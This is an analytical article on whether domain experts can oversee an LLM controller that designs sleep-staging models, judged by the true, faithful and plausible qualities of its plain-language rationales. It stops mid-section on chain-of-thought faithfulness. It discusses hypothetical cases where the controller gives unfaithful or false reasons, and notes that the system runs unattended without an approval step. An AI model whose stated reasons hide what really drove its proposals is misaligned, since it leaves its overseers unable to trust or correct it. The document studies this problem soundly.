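# Explaining an LLM Controller's Reasoning to Domain Experts Who Oversee Automated Model Development

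## What the controller does and what the domain expert sees

Automated machine learning (AutoML) uses software to make design decisions that engineers would otherwise make by hand, such as how to prepare the data, what kind of model to train, how big to make it and which training settings to use. Neural architecture search is the branch of AutoML that looks for good neural network layouts. In some recent systems, a large language model (LLM) runs the search. It reads the results of past training runs, writes down what is wrong with the current model, proposes a change and gives its reasons in plain language. An LLM in this role is called the controller, and the explanation it writes for people is called the rationale.

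Plain-language reasons could let domain experts who don't program supervise the work. A sleep physician knows what dreaming sleep looks like on a recording but may never have written code. If the physician can read the rationale, notice a mistake and get it corrected, a hospital could develop its own models without an engineer at every step. Whether that works depends partly on the rationale and partly on what the physician can find out about it.

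The term "controller" predates LLMs. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used it for a small neural network that described an image classifier as a string of numbers, such as the filter height, filter width and number of filters for each layer. Their software built each described network, trained it and measured its accuracy on images it had not trained on. The controller used that accuracy as a reward to learn which designs to make more probable. One search tested 12,800 designs, training 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. The controller produced no explanations, so a person could not find out from it why a layer had 48 filters.

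Zoph and Le used three separate sets of images, and anyone who judges such a search needs to know the difference between them. Each network learned from a training set of 45,000 images, and the search compared designs on a validation set of 5,000 others. After thousands of comparisons, the winning design has won partly because it happens to suit those 5,000 images, so its validation score overstates how well it will do on new images. Engineers call it overfitting when a model fits the data used to build or choose it better than it fits new data. Zoph and Le therefore kept a separate test set and computed the test result only once, for the network that had done best in validation.

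An LLM controller writes program code instead of the numbers that older controllers emitted, and it can write prose alongside the code. Several systems now store that prose and feed it back into the search. *Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory* (Gu, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) records the problem, the suggestion and the outcome for each recent attempt. The system in *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) stores its history of hypotheses in natural language. In *BCIJelly* (2026), a toolkit for decoding brain signals, an LLM examines why a decoder failed validation before designing a replacement part.

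LLMs don't clearly search better than older methods. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave nine methods 24 hours of computing each to tune a small language model, scored in bits per byte, where lower is better. A classical statistical method reached 0.9768. The best LLM working alone, Claude Opus 4.6 with freedom to edit the training code, reached 0.9770, and a hybrid of the same LLM with a classical optimizer reached 0.9739. When confined to a fixed list of settings, several LLMs did worse than random search. Stronger models have appeared since spring 2026. Still, if the LLM's advantage in search is this uncertain, much of the case for using one is that it gives readable reasons.

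### The recordings and the five stages of sleep

The most explicit promise about domain experts comes with a system for sleep staging, the labelling of a night's sleep by stage. The recording combines an electroencephalogram (EEG), which picks up brain waves from the scalp, an electrooculogram (EOG), which tracks eye movements, and an electromyogram (EMG), which measures muscle tone at the chin. Under the current American rules, the scorer labels each 30-second interval with the stage that fills most of it (StatPearls, *EEG Normal Sleep*, 2026).

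StatPearls (2026) describes the five stages a scorer can choose from, which are wake, N1, N2, N3 and REM. N1 is the light sleep of the first few minutes and makes up about 5% of the night's sleep. N2 makes up about 45% and is marked in the EEG by short bursts called spindles and large single waves called K-complexes. N3, or deep sleep, makes up about 25% and shows slow, tall delta waves. REM sleep, in which people dream, makes up the remaining 25%. During REM the eyes dart about and the skeletal muscles go slack, a condition known as atonia. Scorers want the chin sensor to detect this atonia because the EEG alone can look much like that of a waking person.

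The data come from PhysioNet's public *Sleep-EDF Database Expanded* (2013), known as SleepEDFx, which now holds 197 whole-night recordings. Technicians scored them by hand under a 1968 manual that split deep sleep into two stages, which the modern scheme merges into N3. In the 153 recordings made in people's homes, the equipment stored the EEG and EOG a hundred times per second, but it filtered and smoothed the chin EMG and stored only its amplitude, once per second.

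### Fifteen small models and a shared folder

*Data-Local Autonomous LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Multiclass Multimodal Time-Series Classification* (Hardarson, Biedebach and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for places such as hospitals, where the data must stay on site but the strongest LLMs run on external servers.

They first train a binary model, which they call a "binary expert", for each pair of sensor type and sleep stage. Each model is a network that estimates from one kind of signal whether an interval belongs to one stage. With three sensor types and five stages, there are fifteen models. The EMG model for REM receives only the chin signal and outputs the probability that the interval is REM. Ideally, it learns to detect slack muscles, while the EOG model for REM learns to detect rapid eye movements.

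A small fusion network combines the fifteen binary models to choose one of the five stages. Each binary model condenses the interval into a list of numbers, *h*, and then computes its probability as σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *w* and *b* are learned weights and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Once the binary models are trained, the researchers freeze them, remove that last step and join the fifteen lists end to end. The fusion network then learns to predict the stage from the combined list, which gives it more detail than a yes-or-no vote from each model would.

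The controller works to improve the binary models, proposing a new design for one of them in each cycle. A cycle is one round of diagnosis, proposal, training and recording the result. The controller may change how the signal is prepared, the number and width of layers, and how the network pools information over time. It may not change the data splits, training settings or training budget, which stay fixed for the whole search so that scores from different cycles remain comparable.

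The controller and the hospital computer exchange files in a shared folder. The controller writes the code for the new design and an instruction file that names the binary model to replace. A program on the hospital computer checks the instruction, trains the candidate and writes a results file with validation scores, a summary of training progress, the running time and any record of a crash. Because error messages can contain scraps of patient data, a second, smaller LLM on the premises repairs simple bugs. The obvious file for a physician to open is the manifest, a text file that carries the state of the search, recent findings and the rationale of the experiments from one cycle to the next.

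The controller never receives recordings, individual examples from them, or the intermediate values that a network computes from them. Hardarson and colleagues designed it this way for privacy, but the design also limits what a rationale can contain. An F1 score in the text can come from the results file, but a mention of slack muscles in REM sleep comes from what the LLM learned in its own training, before it was used with this hospital's data. No sentence in the rationale can report a direct observation of the patients' signals, even if it reads like one.

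### Scores and results

To follow a rationale the physician needs a few measures. Accuracy is the share of intervals that the model labels correctly. It can hide a failure on a rare stage, so people who work on staging also score each stage separately. For REM, precision is the share of intervals labelled REM that really are REM, and recall is the share of real REM intervals that the model finds. The F1 score combines the two:

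F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 has an F1 of 0.53, somewhat below the ordinary average of the two, 0.6, because the formula gives more weight to the lower value. An F1 of zero means that the model identified no REM intervals correctly.

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all stages. In *SleepStageNet*, a staging network reached F1 scores of 0.822 for wake, 0.801 for N2, 0.698 for N3, 0.649 for REM and 0.395 for N1. Its macro-F1 was 0.673 and its accuracy was 73.9%. Each of the five stages counts equally, so the low N1 score affects the average as much as any other, even though people spend little time in N1. A gain of 0.10 in any one stage raises macro-F1 by 0.02.

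AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms, is another measure for yes-or-no models. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen REM interval higher than a randomly chosen interval of another stage, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on how the model ranks the intervals, while F1 also depends on the cut-off above which the model answers yes, so the same model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

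Hardarson and colleagues compared three versions on SleepEDFx. A single network trained on the whole task reached 82.9% test accuracy. The fifteen binary models with fusion reached 84.7% before any search and 87.9% after 30 cycles of search. The gains were concentrated in the weakest binary models, those for N3 and REM. Thirty cycles over fifteen models averages two attempts per model, which is too few for a brute-force search.

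The 87.9% result is around the middle of the range for published systems on the same data, which runs from 82.8% to 94.0%. It measures how often the model matches the technicians who labelled the collection it learned from. Hardarson and colleagues also describe it as beyond the variability among human scorers, and *YASA automated sleep staging performance across seven nights of normal sleep* cites 82.6% as the agreement among people in large studies. That figure measures how often many scorers agree with each other on one set of recordings, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

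The other results are mixed. Hardarson and colleagues also took 21 data sets from a standard benchmark collection, including handwriting and hand gestures, and ran the search on 15 of them, mostly for ten cycles. Test accuracy rose on five, stayed the same on seven and fell on three. The largest rise, from 32.7% to 44.1%, was on measuring the alcohol in spirits, where the starting model was poor and the search ran for 60 cycles. The largest fall, from 85.2% to 80.1%, was on a data set with only 30 training examples. They attribute the falls to overfitting, which is plausible because with so little data a design can easily score best in validation by luck.

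None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the controller's reasoning. No search with random proposals ran for the same 30 cycles on the sleep data, so the 3.2 points measure what the search achieved as a whole, not how much the diagnoses contributed. That contribution is what matters to a physician who means to rely on the diagnoses.

### The rationale about REM sleep

Hardarson and colleagues describe the controller's rationale from one cycle of their sleep experiments. The controller wrote that REM was the combined model's weakest class and that improving it would raise macro-F1 the most. It also wrote that the EMG model had an F1 of zero for REM, although low muscle tone is characteristic of REM. It therefore proposed simple features based on the amplitude of the muscle signal and predicted strong gains in precision.

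This explanation reads well. It starts from a weakness, finds a sensor that contributes nothing where, given the physiology, it should contribute a lot, and ends with a remedy a physician can picture. But its steps are of different kinds. That REM was weakest and that the EMG model scored zero can be checked against the results. The statement about muscle tone is textbook physiology, and both StatPearls articles agree with it. The claim about macro-F1 mixes arithmetic with a forecast, because the weakest stage has the most room to improve but that improvement may not be achievable. Only training can show whether the amplitude features help. Hardarson and colleagues don't report whether they did, only where the gains fell over the search as a whole.

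A sleep physician might also question the first step, because the weakest stage is usually N1. It was the weakest in *SleepStageNet*, and people struggle with it too. *Polysomnography in Transition* cites a meta-analysis in which agreement among human scorers was 0.24 for N1 and 0.69 for REM, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The controller may well have been right about the model it was working on at the time, but somebody should check a claim like this against the record before acting on it.

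From this one example, Hardarson and colleagues conclude that users can see which sensor and stage the system is working on and why, so a domain expert can monitor the process and use domain knowledge "to control the model development" without the machine-learning skill to implement the changes. They also warn that opening machine learning to people without that background could produce models that nobody has properly validated, that overfit, or whose results users misread, with clinically misleading consequences. They mention accountability frameworks, special training for domain experts and more explainable models as possible safeguards.

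That last safeguard is a little circular, since explainability was supposed to make the tool safe for domain experts in the first place. A bigger problem is that Hardarson and colleagues report no user study. Their experiments measure model accuracy, and no physician in them reads a rationale, accepts or rejects a proposal, or catches an error. They also don't describe a step at which a person approves an instruction before the local machine carries it out, and one of the system's advertised strengths is that it runs unattended. That a domain expert can use the rationale to steer the system is a reasonable hypothesis, supported by one promising example.

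### True, faithful, plausible

Judging that hypothesis requires separating three properties of a rationale that readers tend to confuse when the writing is fluent. A rationale is true if its statements match the results and the world, faithful if the stated reasons produced the decision, and plausible if it convinces the reader.

The standard source for the last two terms is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). It defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, and it points out that a system can easily have one without the other. If engineers train a component on explanations that people wrote, it will learn to produce text that sounds like a good explanation, but nothing in that training ties the text to how the decision was made. Faithfulness also doesn't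 guarantee truth, because a model can faithfully report a reason that is wrong.

The REM rationale can be varied to show each gap. (These variations are invented; nobody has reported them of the actual system.)

Suppose every statement in the rationale is correct, but the controller would have proposed amplitude features whatever the results file contained, because published code for sleep staging is full of them. The rationale would then be true but unfaithful. This is plausible. Hardarson and colleagues warn that an LLM may reproduce well-documented recipes for familiar benchmarks. Their concern is how to interpret the scores, but it also applies to the reasons the controller gives.

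Now suppose the controller reads the wrong line of the results file and takes the EMG model's N1 score of zero as the score for REM. It proposes amplitude features for REM because of that zero, and would have proposed something else if it had read the correct score. The rationale is faithful because it gives the controller's actual reason for the proposal, but it is false because it cites the wrong score.

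A rationale can be plausible but false. Suppose the controller writes that the EMG model fails on REM because the chin electrode often comes loose during the night. Any sleep physician has seen that happen, but the controller had no recordings from which it could have learned this. Suppose the real cause is a line of code that rescales every interval to the same amplitude, which erases the difference between tense and slack muscles. The physician would probably have found that explanation technical and a bit beside the point, so a true rationale can also seem unconvincing.

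The three questions also call for different kinds of work. Plausibility needs no extra work, because readers judge it as they read. Checking truth means comparing the explanation with the record, or sometimes with a textbook. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could tell by reading whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe the decision process directly either. They rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, and the results can vary from one task or model to another. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it a mistake to demand a yes-or-no answer, because every explanation simplifies. They prefer to ask whether an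 explanation is faithful enough to be useful in practice for a given task and kind of case.

An unfaithful explanation can help a physician decide whether to accept an output, so one might object that physicians don't need faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights sensible-looking words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the program reached its answer.

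Steering requires more than that. Suppose the physician knows that the home recordings in SleepEDFx already store the chin signal as an amplitude, and tells the controller that they contain no raw muscle signal to extract one from. This correction should change what the controller does next if its stated reasoning about muscle tone drove the proposal. But if the proposal came from a remembered recipe, the controller may just reword its rationale and propose the same features again.

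## Checking claims that a class is weak or a sensor is failing

Before a physician can correct the controller, someone has to find out which of its statements are wrong. The REM rationale is a few lines long, but it contains six claims that need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Kind | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| REM is the combined model's weakest class | Measurement | The results file, with the number of intervals behind each score |
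| Improving REM would raise macro-F1 the most | Arithmetic and a forecast | A calculator for the room to improve, training for the rest |
| The EMG model has an F1 of zero for REM | Measurement | The results file |
| Muscle tone is low in REM | Domain fact | The physician |
| The EMG model fails because it lacks amplitude features | Diagnosis | Tests on the data and the training run |
| Amplitude features will bring strong precision gains | Prediction | A new training run |

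The diagnosis is easy to miss because the controller never states it. The controller cites a zero score and a fact about muscle tone, then proposes a remedy that only makes sense if the old model failed because it lacked amplitude information. That inference can be wrong even if both facts are right. The physician's own knowledge may make the error harder to notice, because recognizing the statement about muscle tone as correct makes the rest seem more credible.

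Hardarson, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Staging by the Book*, tried a similar split on explanations from a different program, which applies the American scoring rules as fixed code and logs its reason for every stage it assigns. A reviewer with scoring experience looked at 20 random intervals from one night and judged separately whether the program had detected the right events in the signals, applied the right rule, and correctly treated the stage as definite or as carried over from its neighbours. Whenever the reviewer rejected the stage, the detected events were wrong. When the reviewer accepted the stage, all three parts were correct in only 71% of cases. Twenty intervals from a night that the developers had also used for tuning is weak evidence, but it suggests checking the factual claims about the recording first.

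### Whether the weakest class is the one to fix

Macro-F1 weights the five stages equally, so improving one stage can raise it by at most one fifth of the gap between that stage's F1 and 1. The published results for *DualStabSleepNet* (2026), a staging network, are detailed enough to calculate this limit on 192,210 intervals of Sleep-EDF. The last two columns below follow from the published counts, recalls and F1 scores.

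| Stage | Share of intervals | F1 | Most it could add to macro-F1 | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 33% | 0.943 | 0.011 | 20% |
| N1 | 11% | 0.626 | 0.075 | 35% |
| N2 | 36% | 0.903 | 0.019 | 27% |
| N3 | 7% | 0.846 | 0.031 | 9% |
| REM | 13% | 0.892 | 0.022 | 9% |

N1 has by far the most room for improvement, but it isn't necessarily the best stage to target. Ten models with stage scores on these recordings have N1 F1 scores between 0.40 and 0.62, and human scorers barely agree on the stage. If two technicians would label the same interval differently, no network design can match both. An engineer might gain more by working on N3, even though it has less than half as much room for improvement.

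The controller therefore needs another reason to expect that REM performance can be improved. A comparison with other models could provide one. If the hospital's model scored 0.70 on REM while published models scored 0.89 on the same recordings, closing the gap would add about 0.04 to macro-F1, and others would already have shown that this is possible. The search history could provide another reason if earlier changes to REM models had affected the score.

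Sometimes the right response to a weak class is to stop trying to improve it. *How Far Can Wearable-Compatible Signals Go?* (2026) examines sleep staging from heart rhythm, breathing and blood oxygen, without an EEG. The F1 for N1 stayed below 0.20 with every combination of sensors. The paper recommends leaving N1 out of such reports or merging it into a "light sleep" category. A physician can make that change and knows whether separating N1 from other light sleep matters for the patients in question, but a controller that has to raise a five-class macro-F1 can't, because its list of classes is fixed.

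The choice of measure also affects which class looks worst. N2 has a high F1 in the table but still accounts for more than a quarter of all errors because it is so common. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) uses separate measures for a group's coverage, which is the share of all errors that fall in it, and its error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers in it for each right one. N1 has a coverage of 35% and an error ratio of 0.61, while REM has 9% and 0.09. N2 has high coverage but a low error ratio (0.10), so a warning about N2 would mostly concern intervals the model gets right.

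Other results add to the doubt that REM was the weakest stage. N1 is the lowest-scoring stage for every model with stage scores in the *DualStabSleepNet* comparison, across four collections of recordings. *NeuroLingua* (2025) tested EEG and EOG channels separately and reports N1 scores below 0.50 for each. If the results file does show that REM was weakest, one possible explanation is that the model makes poor use of the eye signal, since *NeuroLingua* found EOG especially helpful for REM. In that case, the EOG model would be the first place to look, rather than the EMG model.

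### Small samples and the lowest of many scores

A results file usually gives a score to three decimals but not its uncertainty. Suppose the file lists a recall of 0.70 for REM, and the validation set has 60 REM intervals. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* examples is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so here it is √(0.7 × 0.3/60) = 0.059. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 0.12, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.82. If another stage has a recall of 0.75 on a similar number of intervals, these scores aren't enough to tell which stage is weaker.

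The formula assumes the 60 examples are unrelated, but intervals from the same patient are related. If one patient's chin electrode was badly placed, the model may fail on all of that patient's REM sleep. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of examples per patient and ρ is the correlation between results from the same patient. With six patients, ten intervals each and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 2.8 and the margin grows from 0.12 to 0.19.

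The difference is larger with whole nights. Hardarson and colleagues tested their sleep model on 10,774 intervals, which is about nine nights at the usual length of these recordings after trimming. If the split kept nights whole and REM made up its usual 13%, there were about 1,400 REM intervals, or 160 a night. For a recall of 0.70, the simple formula gives a margin of 0.024, but a ρ of just 0.1 raises it to about 0.10. They don't give the size of the validation set, which the controller's scores come from. A better method is to compute the score for each patient and work out the margin from the differences between patients, as *How Far Can Wearable-Compatible Signals Go?* does for its 195 sleepers.

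The lowest score in a long list also tends to understate that model's true performance. The sleep system has 25 binary models if we count by channel instead of by sensor type, because its search plots show two EEG and two EOG channels. Suppose all 25 had a true recall of 0.70, each measured on 60 independent examples. We would expect the lowest measured recall to be about 0.58 by chance alone. A controller that reported that model as failing would be describing noise, and the recall would probably rise on the next measurement, whatever the controller had changed.

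Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, analyzed the general problem for models whose accuracy differs between groups of people. On average, the observed variance between group scores equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance, so it overstates the differences. They simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 equal groups. All six summary measures they examined exaggerated the gaps, especially when the groups were many and small. On census income data, a model appeared to differ clearly across race and age groups in how many high earners it found. After correction, they could no longer rule out that it performed equally across the groups.

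One remedy is to find the weakness in one half of the data and confirm it in the other. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, do this for the errors of language models. They first shuffle the labels that define each group to see how large a gap chance alone can produce, and only follow up gaps larger than that. In a test with a planted difficulty, the error rate on the hard questions was 67 percentage points higher in the half used to find the pattern and 48 points higher in the other half, so the pattern was real but looked stronger in the half where they found it. On two public benchmarks, none of the 48 candidate patterns passed the first screen.

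That doesn't show the benchmarks had no weak spots. Repantis and colleagues ran simulations with 55 to 80 questions in each half, which confirmed a true gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time and detected gaps reliably only at 36 points or more. A hospital with a few dozen examples of a class has much the same problem. It can confirm a very large weakness but needs more patients to confirm smaller ones.

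### How a useful model gets an F1 of zero

The claim that the EMG model scores zero for REM seems to be the most serious criticism in the rationale. Suppose 130 of 1,000 intervals are REM, close to the share in Sleep-EDF. The model estimates the probability that each interval is REM and labels it REM if the probability is above 0.5. Suppose also that it has learned only to distinguish slack muscles from tense ones, and gives every slack interval a probability of 0.37 and every tense one 0.04.

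| | REM | Other stages |
|---|---|---|
| Slack, probability 0.37 | 104 | 174 |
| Tense, probability 0.04 | 26 | 696 |
| Answered "yes" at a cut-off of 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Answered "no" at a cut-off of 0.5 | 130 | 870 |

The model never predicts REM because none of its probabilities reaches 0.5. Its F1 is therefore zero, although its accuracy is 87%. Yet its probabilities are right, since 104 of the 278 slack intervals (37%) are REM, and its AUC is 0.80, well above guessing. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2, without changing the network, would let it find 104 of the 130 REM intervals with 174 false alarms, raising its F1 to 0.51.

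A chin sensor could easily behave like this. In the scoring rules that *Staging by the Book* turns into code, an interval counts as definite REM only if it has low chin tone, rapid eye movements, and low-amplitude, mixed-frequency brain waves, with no spindles or K-complexes. Low chin tone alone is far from sufficient, so a model that receives only the chin signal may be correct never to give REM a probability above one half.

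### Five causes of a zero

A cut-off that doesn't suit the model is the easiest cause to rule out. If the results file includes the AUC, a value well above 0.5 suggests the cut-off is the problem. Hardarson and colleagues list AUC among the measures their system can use, though their plots of the search show F1.

Class imbalance produces the same pattern in a different way. When only 13% of examples are REM, a network can reduce its training error considerably by giving every interval a low probability of REM. Engineers counter this by giving more weight to errors on the rare class. In the example above, weighting REM by 870/130, or 6.7, would raise the 0.37 to 0.80, and the model would start answering yes. Hardarson and colleagues say they apply such weighting "as needed". If the log records that this model was trained with it, an unsuitable cut-off is a less likely explanation, and the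 remaining three deserve more attention.

Training can also fail. The training summary then shows a crash or an error that never falls, and the model does no better on the examples it learned from than on new ones. A fair test is to run the same design again from a different random start. Another is to check a related model. If the EMG model for wake works and came from the same code, the file reading and the training program probably work too.

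Bad scaling is harder to catch because nothing crashes. Many programs rescale each interval, which helps with brain waves, where the shape matters, but erases muscle tone. The program in *Staging by the Book* judges whether tone is low by comparing an interval with the chin signal over the whole night, because the level differs between recordings. A network that receives 30 seconds at a time has no such baseline, so it may misjudge tone even without rescaling. Printing the values for a few REM and wake intervals before and after preparation would show whether the difference in tone between them remains.

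The last possibility is that the sensor carries no usable information about the class. To test this, somebody on site can calculate the average chin amplitude in each interval, compare REM with the other stages, and compute the AUC of that average. If the average separates the stages before preparation but not after, the scaling removed the difference. If it doesn't separate them in either case, more complex features might still work, so the case for "no signal" is strong only when several quite different designs fail in the same way. *Comparative Analysis of State-of-the-Art Foundation Models for Sleep Analysis Under Channel Reduction* (2026) provides this kind of evidence about the heart signal. Used alone, the heart signal gave F1 scores near zero for N1 and N3, and replacing the EEG with it lowered the macro-F1 of five differently built models by 0.28 to 0.42.

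The amplitude features proposed in the REM rationale make sense only if scaling failed or the network can't derive amplitude on its own. They wouldn't fix a bad cut-off or missing weights, but they might appear to work if the engineer's new code also happened to set the weights properly.

### What the chin sensor in Sleep-EDF recorded

A physician who knows how the recordings were made can narrow down the possible causes further. The home recordings in Sleep-EDF contain only the chin signal's amplitude, stored once per second. According to PhysioNet, the other 44 recordings come from a hospital study of the sleeping pill temazepam and contain the chin signal itself, stored 100 times per second.

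The two kinds of file need different treatment. A muscle signal swings above and below zero, so its plain average is close to zero whether the muscle is tense or slack, and software has to calculate the size of the swings. In the home recordings that step is already done, so the plain average is a good feature. Code written for one kind will give wrong results on the other, and a system that doesn't distinguish them could easily produce a useless EMG model. PhysioNet's *Sleep-EDF Database*, the page for the original small release, warns that the unit of the stored amplitude is related to the usual root-mean-square but isn't the same, so a threshold in microvolts from another study may not fit.

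Hardarson and colleagues don't say which recordings they used, but they list 123,061 intervals for training and testing. Forty-four hospital nights of about nine hours hold roughly 47,500, so unless the intervals overlap, more than half must come from the home recordings. They also give a single length for the sleep signals, 3,000 values per interval, which is 30 seconds at 100 values per second. A home recording has only 30 chin values per interval. Either that length applies only to the faster signals, or the software stretched 30 values into 3,000. In the second case, a network built to find short patterns would have received nearly flat lines.

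On that reading, the controller's proposal was sensible, because the home recordings contain only amplitude, and a few simple numbers would suit that better than a network designed for waves. But the controller's reason, that REM has low muscle tone, would be only half of the explanation. The physician's half would also change the instructions, since the new code should average the stored values and compare them with the rest of the night.

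Other evidence counts against the "no signal" explanation. Removing the EMG from *DualStabSleepNet* lowered its macro-F1 from 84.2 to 82.8 on the widely used Sleep-EDF-78 set, which *Toward Interpretable Sleep Stage Classification Using Cross-Modal Transformers* (2022) identifies as the 153 home recordings. The slow chin signal therefore seems to contribute something, at least to that network.

PhysioNet lists one horizontal EOG (eye-movement) channel for this collection, but Hardarson and colleagues show rows for a left and a right one in their search plots and don't explain where the second came from. If it's a copy, the controller may be using cycles to improve the same sensor twice. A sleep physician is more likely than a programmer to find two eye channels in this collection strange.

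### Whether a weak sensor matters after fusion

A binary model with an F1 of zero can still help the combined system, because the fusion network uses each model's list of numbers rather than its yes-or-no answer.

In the example, the chin sensor can change the fusion network's result even though its own model never predicts REM. Slack muscles are four times as common in REM as in other stages (80% against 20%). Suppose the brain and eye signals give an interval a 40% probability of REM. If the chin signal adds independent evidence, slack muscles raise that to 73% and tense muscles lower it to 14%. Conversely, a sensor can do well alone but add nothing to the fusion network because it only repeats what the EEG already provides.

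An engineer can test this directly by removing the sensor's contribution. One way is to leave the fusion network as it is and randomly shuffle the chin model's outputs across intervals, which shows how much the network relies on them. The other is to retrain the fusion network without them, which shows whether the other sensors can compensate. If shuffling lowers performance but retraining without the sensor doesn't, the network was using information from the chin signal that the other sensors also provide. Retraining takes little compute here because the binary models stay frozen. The comparison should include the F1 for REM, because an overall score can hide a loss in one stage.

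If neither test changes anything, the chin signal may be redundant, or the network may be neglecting it. Neglect is a known problem in networks trained on several sensors together. Once the network fits most of the training labels from the strongest sensor, it has few errors left to learn from about the others. Adding sensors therefore doesn't always improve results. In *Comparative Analysis of State-of-the-Art Foundation Models for Sleep Analysis Under Channel Reduction*, adding the heart signal to the EEG improved only one of six models, though that result alone doesn't show whether the cause was neglect or redundancy. To investigate further, an engineer can train a small network on the chin numbers alone and check whether it gets any intervals right that the combined model gets wrong.

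Hardarson and colleagues train each binary model on one sensor, so a strong EEG signal can't stop the chin model from learning. Training in stages did better than training everything together on the sleep data and on 12 of 21 benchmark datasets. This fits the explanation that a strong sensor can hold back learning from a weaker one during joint training, though the two versions also differ in other ways. The fusion network learns from all the sensors at once, so it can still make little use of one of them.

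This limits how useful the controller's prediction is. Amplitude features might raise the EMG model for REM from zero to 0.5 but barely change the final sleep staging. In *DualStabSleepNet*, the whole chin sensor added 1.4 points of macro-F1 across all five stages. Another system could gain more from the sensor, but a physician who reads "strong precision gains" should ask whether the gains are in the binary model or the final result.

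### How well people identify weak subgroups

Stages and sensors are convenient to check because everyone knows the list in advance. A controller might also claim that the model fails on older patients or in the hour before waking, and then someone has to find that group as well as measure the model's performance on it. Researchers have built tools that cluster a model's similar-looking errors, assuming that a person can look at a cluster and name the weakness.

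In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption. They showed clusters of photographs to 15 computer science students, who wrote down where they thought an object detector was failing, such as on broccoli on pizza. The researchers then gathered new photographs that fitted each description and ran the detector on them. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below normal. Of the 136 descriptions they could test, 51% were correct. The figure was 35% when students saw random errors instead of clusters, and 49% and 73% with the two clustering tools. Only the better tool clearly beat random errors.

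A student's description was no more likely to be correct when it fitted most of the photographs in a cluster. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% across all clusters from the two tools. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the tools pick out errors. A cluster can contain the failed photographs of snowy streets and leave out the many snowy streets on which the detector did well. The three students who looked at the same cluster all gave the same description in only a quarter of cases.

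Like such a cluster, a rationale about a weak class presents a few failures that fit together well, and a reader may take the fit as evidence that the weakness is real. Many evaluations of these tools make the same mistake. *HiBug2* (2025), for instance, asked four machine-learning practitioners which of two tools they preferred on criteria such as coherence and insight, but their preferences can't show whether the weaknesses were real. *LADDER* (2024) has a better procedure for image classifiers. An LLM writes hypotheses about what the classifier depends on, and the software checks whether the error rate is higher on images without the suspected attribute.

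LLMs also write descriptions of failures, and Stringham and colleagues measured how good these are. They took sets of questions with known weak topics, gave an LLM the wrongly answered questions, and scored its descriptions from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the known topics. Simply showing the LLM all the errors gave average scores between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the questions. An established clustering method never scored above 3.3. In their judgment, a description that scores 3 often omits something important and can mislead. Adding the failing model's written reasoning to the input had mixed effects. In some cases where it made the descriptions worse, they shifted towards vague remarks about complexity.

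They then taught failure descriptions to 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and tested how well they could predict when an older LLM would fail, before and after the teaching. Eighteen improved. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everyone answered the same 20 questions twice and there was no untaught group. People's predictions became more accurate on ten subjects but less accurate on four, in one case falling from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit.

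A sleep physician given a correct warning about REM could make the same error by distrusting every interval with slack muscles. None of these studies tested domain experts on their own data, so it is unknown whether a physician would do better than the students. Still, the remedy Johnson and colleagues suggest, looking for counterexamples, is easy to apply here. To check a claim about REM, a physician could draw REM intervals at random from several patients, including intervals the model got right, and count how often it fails.

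## When a language model's stated reasons match what drives its answer

These checks show whether a rationale is true, but not whether it is faithful. The REM rationale could pass all of them even if the controller proposed amplitude features for a reason that the rationale leaves out.

Researchers test faithfulness by working out what should happen if the stated reasons were the real ones, then checking whether it does. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind such tests. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each contributes independently. They think hardly any explanation could pass such tests on every input. A single counterexample can show that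 a method isn't strictly faithful, while passing a test only makes faithfulness more likely.

Most of the evidence concerns reasoning traces, or chains of thought, which are the text a model writes before its answer. Many researchers treat this text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret the model. Among medical AI papers, 16 of 42 do.

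### Why faithfulness doesn't show in the text

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much single steps of a trace matter. They cut the trace just before a step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same with the step included. The importance of a step *a* after the text *s* is the difference between the two shares:

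A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

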